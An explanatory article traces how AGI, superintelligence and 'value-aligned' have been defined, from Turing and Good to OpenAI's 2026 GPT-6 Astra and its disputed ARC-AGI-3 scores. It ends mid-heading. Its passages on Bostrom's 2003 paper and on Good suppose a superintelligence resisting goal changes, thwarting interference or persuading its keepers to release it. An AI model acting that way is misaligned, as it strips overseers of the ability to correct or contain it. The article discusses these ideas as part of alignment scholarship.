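# AGI, Superintelligence and the Meaning of "Value-Aligned"

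## What the three terms describe and where they come from

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that handles about as wide a range of cognitive tasks as a human does, at roughly human level. Artificial superintelligence (ASI), or superintelligence, far exceeds humans in virtually all cognitive domains. Both terms describe what a system is able to do, while "value-aligned" describes what it tries to do. A value-aligned system pursues what is good by human values, even where nobody has given it an instruction. Someone who calls a system a "value-aligned superintelligence" is therefore making separate claims about its ability and its aims, and needs separate evidence for each.

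People often confuse the terms. When OpenAI released its model Astra in September 2026, it suggested that AGI had arrived or was about to. Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, pointed out that by some older definitions AGI arrived several years earlier, while by others AI systems still lack essential faculties. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that many people now say "AGI" when they mean superintelligence, or when they are really asking whether a machine is conscious.

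### Breadth, level and goal

Distinguishing a system's breadth (how many kinds of task it handles), its level (how well it handles them) and its goal (what it is trying to achieve) clears up much of the confusion about these terms. "AGI" refers mainly to breadth, with a rough minimum level. "Superintelligence" means that both breadth and level are very high. "Value-aligned" describes only the goal, so it can apply to a weak system as well as a strong one.

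| System | Breadth | Level | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pocket calculator | Arithmetic | Far above any human | None; it carries out whatever the keys dictate |
| Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer of the 1990s | Chess | Around that of the best humans | To win the game |
| An early chatbot | Open-ended | Uneven, often poor | Hard to say; its makers trained it to predict the next word |
| An imagined superintelligence | Virtually everything | Far above any human | The definition leaves it open |

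Musser uses calculators and early chatbots to show that breadth and level of ability vary independently. Calculators are superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models, the networks behind chatbots, were general but barely articulate. The chess computer Deep Blue is a standard example of narrow AI, which performs one task or a small family of tasks, sometimes far better than any human. The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) that Deep Blue was not a superintelligence because it was smart in only one domain and, even there, was not vastly better than the best players.

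People disagree about how capable a system must be to count as AGI. Agüera y Arcas thinks breadth is enough, and dates AGI to the moment when machines acquired language. He and the computer scientist Peter Norvig argued for this view in a 2023 essay, because the language models of the time could do things they hadn't been directly trained to do. According to AISafety.info, a website of introductory articles on the dangers of AI, some people called Gato an AGI for much the same reason, since it was a single model that could perform many tasks. The site adds that people more often reserve the term for systems with at least human-level general competence. Neither definition requires an AGI to have a particular goal.

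The AISafety.info article lists about a dozen labels for powerful AI, and nearly all of them also specify an ability or an effect. Examples include "transformative AI" (powerful enough to change society), "seed AI" (able to start improving itself) and "human-level AI". Joe Carlsmith's "APS-AI" requires that the system plan and pursue goals, but it doesn't specify which goals. Knowing that a machine meets one of these descriptions is therefore not enough to tell whether to welcome it.

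This gap in the definitions is a more modest point than the well-known orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom (2012) proposed in *The Superintelligent Will*. The thesis is that artificial minds could combine almost any level of intelligence with almost any final goal. That is a contestable claim about which minds are possible, and the difference between capability and goals does not depend on it. Someone who believes that every sufficiently intelligent being would come to hold good values still needs separate words for intelligence and values to state that belief.

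### Ultraintelligent machines, AGI and superintelligence

The idea of a machine that outthinks people is much older than the current terms. Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, traces it to a warning from Alan Turing in 1951. Turing reasoned that if a machine could think at all, it might think more intelligently than humans. He added that even if people kept such machines subservient, for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments, humans, as a species, should feel greatly humbled.

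The British statistician I. J. Good gave the first careful definition in his 1965 paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine would be better at it than its makers and could design even better machines. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind. His definition guarantees the first round of improvement, but an explosion also requires each round to make the next one possible fairly quickly, which Good assumes without arguing for it.

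Good's paper opens with the claim that the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine. But his most famous remark, that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, came with the condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good (1959) had put the condition differently in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, where he wrote that the outcome might be a utopia or the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing would be to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings". A docile machine accepts control, but a machine with the aim of serving people might do good without any control, or might resist control if it judged that people would be better served that way. Good did not dwell on this difference, and writers on alignment have argued about it ever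 since.

The term "artificial general intelligence" came from a paper about arms races, *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997). Gubrud feared that self-replicating factories and advanced AI would destabilise any confrontation between well-matched powers. He used "advanced artificial general intelligence" to mean systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", that reason with general knowledge, and that can do the work of a human mind in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations, from running a mine to planning a battle. They need not resemble a brain or be conscious. He thought they would probably surpass human capability from the start, because even a machine that merely reproduced human intelligence would never tire, would have direct access to calculators and databases, and would be easy to copy without twenty years of schooling.

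Gubrud mentioned the worry that machines might escape human control, but he was more frightened by a technology "committed to warfare and divided against itself". He imagined a war machine that governments could order into action without delay or resistance. Such a machine does exactly what its commanders want, so the danger lies in their aims. A term that grew out of this concern did not need a word about the machine's own goals.

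The coinage did not spread. In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, Ben Goertzel describes how the phrase was coined again in about 2002, when he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on approaches to powerful AI "at the human level and beyond". Goertzel thought their working title, "Real AI", was too controversial, so he asked friends for alternatives. Shane Legg, who had once worked for him and later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel did not love it, but he liked the other options less. One was "strong AI", the term the inventor Ray Kurzweil was using. It implied that everyone else's systems were weak, and philosophers already used it for John Searle's different question of whether a program that behaves as if it has a mind really has one. Goertzel learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later. He dates the book to 2005, but an IBM article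 explaining AGI dates it to 2007.

According to Musser, the people who adopted the name AGI had held on to the ambition of building thinking machines through the "AI winter" of the 1990s, when the field was at a low point and anyone who spoke of that goal risked looking like a crank. They used "narrow AI" for what everyone else was doing. The Turkish broadcaster TRT World quotes a definition by Goertzel and Pennachin that requires a reasonable degree of self-understanding and self-control, the ability to solve varied problems in varied contexts, and the ability to learn to solve problems that were unknown when the system was made. The definition does not use human ability as a standard. Goertzel treats generality and degree of intelligence as separate quantities, and concedes that no real system will ever be totally general. He and his colleagues expected AGI to become superintelligence because,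 as he told Musser, "the human level is an arbitrary point".

"Superintelligence" acquired its standard meaning in the same years. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) defines it as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. The paper mostly estimates how many operations a second a brain performs and when hardware might match it. Its definition explicitly leaves open what the intellect consists of and whether it has experiences. It also does not mention goals, so anyone who adopted the definition and cared about the outcome had to add a requirement about goals.

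### From "Friendly" to "aligned"

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), was using the term "Friendly AI" by 2001. The introductory article *What is Friendly AI?* (2001) describes a Friendly AI as one whose actions are, on the whole, beneficial to humans and humanity. Yudkowsky's nearly book-length *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (June 2001) applied the term to systems that can at least make real-world plans in pursuit of goals, and that may be far more advanced. He expected that AI might pass the human level quickly, so he ruled out any solution that relies on the AI having limited intelligence or believing something false, since it would fail once the AI became intelligent enough. Goertzel wrote one of the endorsements printed at the front, about a year before he began looking for a book title.

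Yudkowsky used the capitalised word "Friendly" for behaviour that a human would roughly call friendly, without assuming that the machine has human feelings of friendship. He admitted that twenty futurists would give twenty answers about which behaviour that is, and he tried to narrow the gap with an invented case. On some planet, two factions fight bitterly over which side of the road to drive on. Both want fewer accidents, and each believes that its own side is safer. A Friendly traffic controller would find out which side is safer and send the cars there. Nobody has to program the answer in advance, because the factions really disagree about a fact, and a machine with their shared aim can work out the answer. Yudkowsky said he could not think of an interesting real dispute that people argue in such terms, and the example doesn't help when people disagree about the ends themselves.

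Yudkowsky also wanted a Friendly AI to do more than obey. A perfect one would do the right thing even if one of its programmers had misjudged what that was, and a "truly perfect" one would do so even if all of them had. Three years later, in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), he described Friendliness as the objective of the AI's builders and warned that his terminology was misleading.

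Bostrom adopted the word in his 2003 paper and tied it to his own definition of superintelligence. He observed that artificial intellects need not share human motives. A superintelligence might have serving humanity as its highest goal and not wish to rebel, or it might have the sole goal of making as many paperclips as possible and resist anyone who tried to change that. Because of its planning ability and the technologies it could develop, the first superintelligence might be able to bring about almost any outcome and thwart any interference. Confining it to an isolated computer with a text interface might not work, since it could persuade its keepers to let it out. Because its designers might be unable to correct it later, Bostrom held that they must give it "human-friendly motivations" from the start. He wrote, "Its top goal should be friendliness," and cited Yudkowsky.

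Bostrom then argued that a friendly goal would last. An agent judges its options by its current goals, so an agent whose top goal is X will not rationally choose to become one that wants Y instead, because it would expect the change to lead to less X. In his comparison, a friend who sets out to become someone who wants to hurt you was never your friend. He noted that the argument may not apply to people, who have competing drives and often no identifiable top goal. It applies to a superintelligence with an explicit goal structure and one clear top goal, and he offered this as a reason to build the machine that way. The argument gives no assurance about a machine built differently, and it applies equally to a bad top goal.

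The paper also describes several ways to fail. Well-meaning programmers could make a mistake in the goal system, and the machine might then turn first the Earth and then parts of space into paperclip factories. It might produce a false utopia, a world that looks desirable now but has irreversibly lost something essential to human flourishing. Or its creators could have it serve only themselves. Bostrom counted this as a failure even though the machine does what its makers intended, because he thought that at least all humans, and probably many other sentient creatures, should get a significant share of the benefits. He suggested that people could make the goal easier to specify by asking the superintelligence to work out what they would have wanted after very long and careful thought. This requires a machine already disposed to answer honestly and act on the result, so he warned against complacency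 about the initial goal. He still concluded that humanity should build superintelligence, with great care, as soon as possible, because it could reduce other dangers, such as warfare with advanced nanotechnology.

The paper did not call any of this alignment, but the description now on Bostrom's website says it is about solving "what is now called the AI alignment problem" before anyone creates superintelligence. Bostrom has since adopted the term himself, telling TRT World that technical ways to "align super-intelligent AI systems" are still to be found. In his praise for Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio described the problem as increasingly intelligent machines "that do what we ask but not what we really intend".

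"Aligned" is less complete than the older term "friendly", which at least suggests goodwill towards people in general. "Aligned" alone does not specify what the system is aligned with. A superintelligence that faithfully served the small group that commissioned it would be aligned with that group, but it would also be one of the failures described in Bostrom's paper. The prefix "value-" is meant to exclude that case, provided it is read as human values rather than the wishes of whoever is in charge.

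## How artificial general intelligence is defined

Two people can agree on everything a system can do and still disagree about whether it is an AGI, because they define the term differently. Nearly all definitions require breadth, but some cover everything a mind can do, while others cover only work that somebody would pay for. The required level of performance depends on the reference group, the people the system is compared with. Knowing more tax law than the median adult is much easier than knowing more than a tax lawyer. Some definitions require autonomy, meaning that the system can finish a piece of work without anyone directing each step. Some require it to learn new skills. A few also include physical work such as cooking, which rules out any system without a robot body.

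### OpenAI's charter

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition explicitly requires autonomy and considers only tasks with economic value. It doesn't specify whether the systems must outperform the median employee or the best specialist in a trade, which are very different standards.

In *Position: Levels of AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) reviewed nine earlier definitions, including this one. They liked that it offers something to measure and doesn't depend on how the machine does the work. But they noted that some abilities people associate with intelligence, such as artistic creativity and emotional intelligence, may have no well-defined economic value. Prices might reflect these abilities indirectly, since creative people sell books and emotionally intelligent people may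 make better chief executives. Another difficulty is that a system produces economic value only once somebody uses it, and laws or social resistance might prevent that however capable the system is.

The standard also changes over time, because work loses much of its economic value when machines make it cheap. The most valuable work today may therefore not consist of the same tasks as in 2018. It is also unclear whether physical work counts. A literal reading includes plumbing and nursing, but Morris and colleagues point out that OpenAI closed its robotics division in 2021, which suggests that the company didn't mean to include them.

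OpenAI has also used a looser definition. Its page *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", with no mention of work or autonomy. An AI adviser that answered every question better than any person but never acted on its own could meet this definition but not the charter's. Neither definition covers the system's goals. The charter applies the phrase "value-aligned" to a rival project, which OpenAI promises to assist if that project comes close to building AGI first.

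### Levels of AGI

Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind replaced the single threshold with a grid that classifies systems by performance and generality. The examples in the grid date from September 2023. The group includes Shane Legg, who had suggested the name AGI to Goertzel.

| Level | Minimum performance on most tasks in scope | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the tasks |
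| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa, Watson | None yet |
| 3: Expert | 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, the image generator Dall-E 2 | None yet |
| 4: Exceptional (originally "Virtuoso") | 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
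| 5: Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None yet; the authors label this cell artificial superintelligence |

"Levels of AGI" rates a general system by the level it reaches on most cognitive tasks, even if it does better on some of them. The paper rated the chatbots of 2023 as Emerging AGI because they wrote short essays and simple code at the Competent level, but their mathematics and factual accuracy were only Emerging. Cognitive tasks include metacognitive ones, such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask a person for help. Physical ability makes a system more general, but an AGI doesn't need it, and it doesn't need to be conscious. A system qualifies by what it could do, even if nobody has put it to work. The paper treats autonomy as a separate question about how people choose to use a system.

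The percentiles refer only to adults who have the relevant skill, so a system's English writing is compared with that of fluent, literate adults. This makes "Competent" a higher standard than it sounds. People who can translate as well as the median translator usually can't do accounting as well as the median accountant, and hardly anyone would reach the skilled median on most cognitive tasks. A Competent AGI would therefore have a wider range of skills than almost any individual.

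The grid also shows how much the older definitions differ. Morris and colleagues place Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's view, that the language models of 2023 were already AGIs, at the Emerging level. They place the definition in OpenAI's charter three levels higher, at Exceptional AGI, and think Competent AGI best fits most other definitions.

The generality side of the grid is much cruder than the performance side. A system that handles a third of human cognitive tasks, for example, does not fit well into either "narrow" or "general". According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) that Morris and colleagues treat generality as binary, and they suggest five levels based on how many tasks an agent has mastered. Morris and colleagues concede that nobody can classify systems unambiguously without a standard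 set of tests. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which builds on their framework, finds that existing tests still don't cover the full breadth of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people.

### Ten domains of a well-educated adult

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, tried to supply the missing measurements. They define AGI as AI whose thinking is at least as versatile and proficient as that of "a well-educated adult". They take the relevant abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human cognitive abilities. Psychologists derived it from a century of test results by grouping tests on which people's scores rise and fall together. The paper uses the theory to define ten domains worth ten percentage points each, and a system that scores 100% is an AGI.

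| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

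The authors call this a jagged profile, with high scores in some domains and very low scores in others. GPT-5 earned full marks in mathematics but none for tasks such as recalling an address the user had mentioned earlier that day. Both models also scored zero on the part of memory retrieval that tests whether a model invents facts. One sample question asks for Napoleon's key strategy in his South African campaign, and the correct response is that he never fought there.

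Hendrycks and colleagues measure AGI against a single educated person. They explicitly reject a "superhuman aggregate" of everyone's expertise, so their AGI wouldn't need to know what a surgeon and a tax lawyer know. Their standard is lower than Morris and colleagues' Competent level in that respect, but stricter in another, because it requires success in every domain and not just on most tasks. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), an audit of AGI definitions, concludes that GPT-5's generation of systems fails Hendrycks and colleagues' definition for that reason.

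The theory behind the domains predates modern AI, so nobody designed it to judge chatbots. According to the audit, however, Hendrycks and colleagues themselves chose the weights, the pass mark and how to adapt the tests. They weighted the domains equally to reward breadth. As a result, a system could score 90% without being able to form new long-term memories, and would then be much less useful as a colleague than one would expect from its score. The definition also leaves open, according to the audit, whether performing well when prompted is enough.

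Hendrycks and colleagues also chose to leave out the body, because they want to measure the mind and not its sensors or limbs. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) counts sixteen broad abilities in an earlier version of the psychological map and notes that the group drops the six physical or sensory ones. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) starts from the same theory but gives sensorimotor ability half the weight in its measure of generality, on the grounds that the body is central to human cognition. Under this formula, a flawless reasoner with no sensorimotor ability would score 50%.

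### Skill-acquisition efficiency

The AI researcher François Chollet argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) against measuring intelligence by a list of skills. Developers can give a system almost any level of skill by building in knowledge or supplying enough practice, he says, but the system may still be unable to handle anything new. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills over a range of tasks, taking into account its priors (what it knew at the start), how much practice it had and how far the tasks differ from what it has met before. If two systems start with similar knowledge and practise unfamiliar tasks for the same time, the more intelligent one ends up with more skill.

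ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* uses this idea to define AGI as a system that can learn every skill people can learn, as efficiently as they do. ARC Prize, a nonprofit that Chollet co-founded, publishes tests based on his theory.

Chollet's definition can rank systems differently from one that measures results, such as the charter's. A machine that needed a million examples to learn bookkeeping might still keep books perfectly, so it would rate well by the charter's standard but poorly by Chollet's. Employers mostly care about the quality of the work, but learning efficiency better predicts how the machine will handle unforeseen problems. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a discussion of Chollet's paper in dialogue form, accepts that efficient learning is one manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the whole "sprawling intuitive notion" reduces to it.

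### Autonomy, generality and intelligence together

The physicist Anthony Aguirre sets the highest standard of the five. In *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, he reserves the term "full" AGI for systems that combine autonomy, generality and intelligence. Such a system performs essentially all human cognitive tasks at or above the level of top experts, without help or oversight. It also learns new skills and transfers them to new domains. Aguirre acknowledges that no human has this type of intelligence, and compares it to what many top experts would have if combined.

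Below full AGI, he distinguishes "weak" AGI, which is general-purpose AI that works at an average human level, from "partial" AGI, which performs most tasks at expert level with limited autonomy. He draws the lines here because the levels would affect society differently. People can use a weak AGI much like a smart temporary worker, but a full AGI could run the company.

| Definition | Range of tasks | Level and reference group | Autonomy | Learning new skills | Physical work |
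|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Most economically valuable work | Outperforms "humans" | Required | Not mentioned | Unclear |
| Morris and colleagues, Competent AGI | Most cognitive tasks | Median adult who has the skill | Separate question | Required | Not required |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Ten cognitive domains | One well-educated adult | Not required | Required, through long-term memory | Excluded |
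| Chollet's approach, in ARC Prize's wording | Any skill a human can acquire | As efficient a learner as a human | Not mentioned | The whole measure | Not specified |
| Aguirre, full AGI | Essentially all cognitive tasks | Top human experts | Required | Required | Not required |

### What OpenAI claimed for GPT-6 Astra

People had a reason to apply these definitions when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, personally believes the company has reached AGI, but that he left users to decide whether Astra qualifies. When a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman said that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract. Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quotes him as calling AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

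OpenAI's written claims were narrower. Its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, calls the model the most intelligent and aligned in the world and lists its test results. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* notes that the launch materials make no formal claim of AGI. Only days earlier, chief executive Sam Altman had reportedly called AGI "a very poorly defined term" and, at best, "an irrelevant marketing term", according to Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra*. Brockman's claim that AGI had arrived was therefore his own opinion, and he did not tie it to the charter or to any other test that Astra could have failed.

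### Two scores on one test

The result that attracted the most attention came from ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize's test of how well a system learns in unfamiliar surroundings. It consists of small turn-based games without instructions, so a player has to explore, work out the rules, discover the goal and reach it. The games require only basic knowledge, and people can solve all of them. Earlier in 2026 the best models scored below 1%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7.

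Astra scored 62.7% in one set-up and 99.9% in another. The set-ups used different harnesses, the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game. ARC Prize's Standard harness works the same way for every company's models. Between moves, the model keeps only the notes it chose to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. A model in the Standard harness may therefore have to work out again what it had understood but not written down.

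Memory made more difference than the amount of reasoning. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that with reasoning effort set to "none", Astra still scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter, 34 points above its best result in the Standard harness. OpenAI had made the case for these settings in July, when *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described how retaining reasoning and condensing long conversations had helped its earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

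The fairer score depends on the comparison. People remember what they were thinking a moment ago, so the Provider Adapter is arguably closer to how a person plays. For comparisons between models, ARC Prize prefers the Standard harness and believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. OpenAI's launch table mixed the two harnesses by listing Astra's 99.9% next to Sol's 7.8%, which TNW traces to the Standard harness. With both models on the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large increase.

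ARC Prize also tested about 500 members of the public and calculated the median number of moves among those who completed each level. In the Provider Adapter, Astra needed fewer moves than the median on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected humans to remain more efficient than AI even after AI learned to finish the games, and it acknowledges that this was not true of Astra.

ARC Prize nevertheless does not call Astra an AGI. When it launched the test, it said that a perfect score would not prove AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, while much of what people learn to do has neither. Astra has shown that it can learn this kind of game as efficiently as a human, but ARC Prize's definition covers any skill a human can acquire.

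### Astra under each definition

Astra does best by Chollet's standard, although the count of moves covers only the experience it gained inside the games. His definition also takes into account what a system starts with, and Astra trained on far more text than any person could read. Unfamiliar games reduce that advantage, but they can't show how much of Astra's success came from efficient learning and how much from the sheer amount of training.

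To meet the charter's definition, Astra must outperform people at most valuable work. OpenAI reports scores of 72.6% on a test of operating a computer and 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of automating business processes. These scores don't show whether human workers would have done better. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, an assessment from early October, adds that Astra ranked lower than Sol on an independent test of workplace tasks from 44 occupations. Astra does a good deal on its own, but OpenAI designed it to wait for the user's input on consequential decisions. The evidence shows that Astra is getting closer to meeting the charter's definition, but falls well short of showing that it already does.

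Under Morris and colleagues' scheme, Astra is at least an Emerging AGI and might be a Competent one. It performs far better than the median skilled adult in some kinds of mathematics and programming, and OpenAI says it has become better at asking questions when appropriate. But the Competent level depends on performance across most cognitive tasks, and there is no agreed list of those tasks or agreed measure of how well skilled adults perform each one, so it is too early to say confidently whether Astra qualifies.

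Hendrycks and colleagues scored only GPT-4 and GPT-5, but those models' two weakest areas give some indication of how Astra would do. OpenAI's coding tool Codex now lets Astra keep notes during a long session and search earlier parts of it, and an examiner would have to decide whether this counts as long-term memory. The paper's stated aim is to test underlying abilities rather than compensatory strategies, which suggests that it would not count. Astra also still invents facts. Live Science reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis measured a hallucination rate of 51% for Astra, down from 92% for Sol, while OpenAI's own test gave 4.2%. The two tests must differ greatly, but neither result suggests the perfect score that this definition requires.

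Aguirre defines full AGI as a system that can do essentially everything top experts do, without supervision. Astra does not meet this definition because it fails at more than half of AutomationBench. Astra is closer to his "partial" AGI, with expert performance on many tasks and limited autonomy.

### Why experienced researchers disagree

The researchers who responded to Astra mostly repeated the standards they already held. Agüera y Arcas, who thinks AGI arrived years before Astra, told Musser that language is an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that mastering it gives a system access to everything else. Predicting the next word of any text requires knowledge of the world as well as grammar, and once a model has both, people can ask it to do an open-ended range of tasks. He concedes that humans are different, since brain damage can destroy a person's language and leave their ability to do mathematics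 or play chess intact. Morris and colleagues agree that generality is essential but object that a model that writes code unreliably isn't yet general in a useful sense.

Goertzel has used Astra and finds that it does only what he could do himself, but faster. He values the speed but finds it lacking in creativity. That Astra does nothing he couldn't do is weaker evidence against AGI than it might appear, because a machine that could do everything Goertzel can do would meet several of these definitions. The lack of creativity is a more serious objection, but it rests on one user's impression.

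Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, objects to the way current models learn. He told Musser that a truly intelligent system would be more compact than a human and would have read far less, yet would learn and reason much better. This resembles Chollet's standard, except that Bach expects the machine to learn much more efficiently than people do, so a system that only matched humans would not meet his standard.

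The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, one of Hendrycks's co-authors, emphasizes reliability. Morris and colleagues quote his definition of AGI as intelligence that is "flexible and general", with resourcefulness and reliability comparable to or beyond that of humans. He also proposed five trials: understanding a film, understanding a novel, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, writing a bug-free program of 10,000 lines and converting ordinary mathematical proofs into symbolic form. Astra has no body, so it cannot attempt the cooking trial, and it is hard to call a model that still invents facts reliable by human standards.

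### Whether "human-level" means anything

Aguirre argues that there is no such thing as human-level intelligence, for two reasons. People differ enormously in their ability at any given kind of cognitive work, so there is no single level to match. Intelligence also has many dimensions, and abilities that usually go together in people need not go together in a machine. Even if everyone agreed on a human level for each ability, an AI would be far above some of those levels and below others. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) gives the example of models that solved complex physics problems in 2024 but couldn't reliably count the letter "r" in "strawberry". It concludes that there is no clear point at which AI reaches human level, and that policy should depend on specific dangerous capabilities, such as carrying out advanced cyberattacks.

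Naming a reference group answers only part of this objection. "A well-educated adult" is much more precise than "human-level", and it makes Hendrycks and colleagues' definition testable. But a machine can still be much better at some tasks than others, so every definition also needs a rule for uneven results. Morris and colleagues accept a system that succeeds at most tasks, while Hendrycks and colleagues require success in all the domains. The same machine can therefore pass one rule and fail the other.

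The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving defends the vague term "AGI" by comparing it to "the Bay Area" as a driving destination. "The Bay Area" is a good description for a driver who is still far away, but it becomes less useful as the driver gets closer and eventually needs an address. When Legg and Goertzel adopted the name AGI, it distinguished their ambition from chess programs and other narrow AI, and hardly anyone needed to know exactly where the boundary lay. Whether Astra is AGI depends on which tasks count and whom the machine has to match, so anyone who now claims that AGI has arrived needs to specify both.

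## How superintelligence is defined

A definition of superintelligence has to specify which tasks count and whom the machine must outperform. Writers mostly agree on the tasks, and nearly all require very high ability in almost everything people do with their minds. They disagree much more about whom the machine must outperform. Some compare it with the best individual human and others with an organisation of thousands of experts, so a machine might meet the first standard long before the second.

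### Bostrom's definitions

Bostrom's 1998 definition requires a superintelligence to be "much smarter" than the best human brains in nearly every field. His examples are scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. The last two examples mean that a machine can't qualify through science and mathematics alone. His 2003 paper keeps the examples but strengthens "much smarter" to "vastly outperforms". His 2014 book *Superintelligence*, as quoted in *AI as IA* (Erler and Müller, 2025), requires that a superintelligence "greatly exceeds" humans in cognitive performance across "virtually all domains of interest".

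The 2014 version changes the comparison from the best human brains to "humans". Taken literally, the new wording sets a considerably lower standard, but Bostrom offered the definition tentatively and may not have intended the change.

All three versions exclude narrow AI. Bostrom ruled out Deep Blue in his 2003 paper, but added that "domain-specific" superintelligences were worth exploring. Erler and Müller use that label for systems that vastly surpass people in one area and can't work outside it, such as Deep Blue and AlphaZero, Google's program for Go, chess and shogi. Bostrom, however, thought that Deep Blue was not vastly better than the best players even at chess. Erler and Müller also discuss a possible AI adviser with superhuman moral reasoning and no other exceptional ability, and they think that specialised systems of this kind could threaten many occupations. "Superintelligence"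 without a qualifier normally means the general kind.

Bostrom does not count companies or the scientific community as superintelligences, even though they do things that no individual could, and he gives two reasons. In his 1998 paper, he wrote that they are not intellects, which he softened in 2003 to the claim that they are not integrated enough to count as intellects. His second reason is that they perform much worse than a single person in many fields. For instance, nobody can have a real-time conversation with "the scientific community".

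*Superintelligence 5*, an online reading group's guide to a chapter of the 2014 book, illustrates the point about integration with the example of someone stealing chewing gum from a shop in a large chain. An employee can respond as fast as any other person, but the chain as a whole adds no new thinking at that moment. Any intelligence it contributes went into its procedures and incentives, perhaps months or years earlier.

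Neither of Bostrom's reasons excludes every group. His definitions explicitly allow a superintelligence to consist of many networked computers, so a group could qualify if its members worked together closely enough to act as one mind and did well in nearly every field.

### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

The chapter describes three possible forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster, so the outside world would seem very slow to it. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects, and its makers can improve it by adding members or organising them better. A quality superintelligence can carry out intellectual tasks that humans can't in practice, even if it is no faster than they are at ordinary ones. The usual analogy is with humans and other animals, since a dog couldn't learn algebra however much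 time it had.

*Superintelligence 5* compares these forms to a baker making a cake faster, making more cakes or making better cakes. Which improvement helps most depends on the job. A person who thought and worked ten times as fast would find a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, but ten ordinary people searching in parallel would find it only a little sooner than one. Groups do best when they can divide a task into parts and work on them simultaneously, and even then they spend effort on communication. The guide suggests that a single fast mind could therefore do anything a comparable group could. A group's most obvious advantage is that its members have different knowledge and approaches, but a fast mind could also try one approach after another.

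The three forms differ in what Bostrom calls their "direct reach", the tasks each can do immediately. He thinks all three have the same "indirect reach", because each could eventually create the others. A very fast mind, for example, might have enough time to design a better kind of mind. This argument assumes that enough speed or enough members can eventually produce quality.

One reader who commented on *Superintelligence 5* doubted that adding members makes a collective more intelligent. He pointed out that the world has far more scientists and composers than it had in the eighteenth century, but not proportionally more Newtons or Mozarts. By his count, significant advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000. Others replied that earlier scientists had already made the easiest discoveries, which would make the decline weak evidence about how well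 minds combine. The participants acknowledged that they had no evidence to clearly distinguish between the explanations. A collective superintelligence also need not share the problems of human science, where researchers can read only a tiny fraction of one another's work.

### From the best individual to a whole research field

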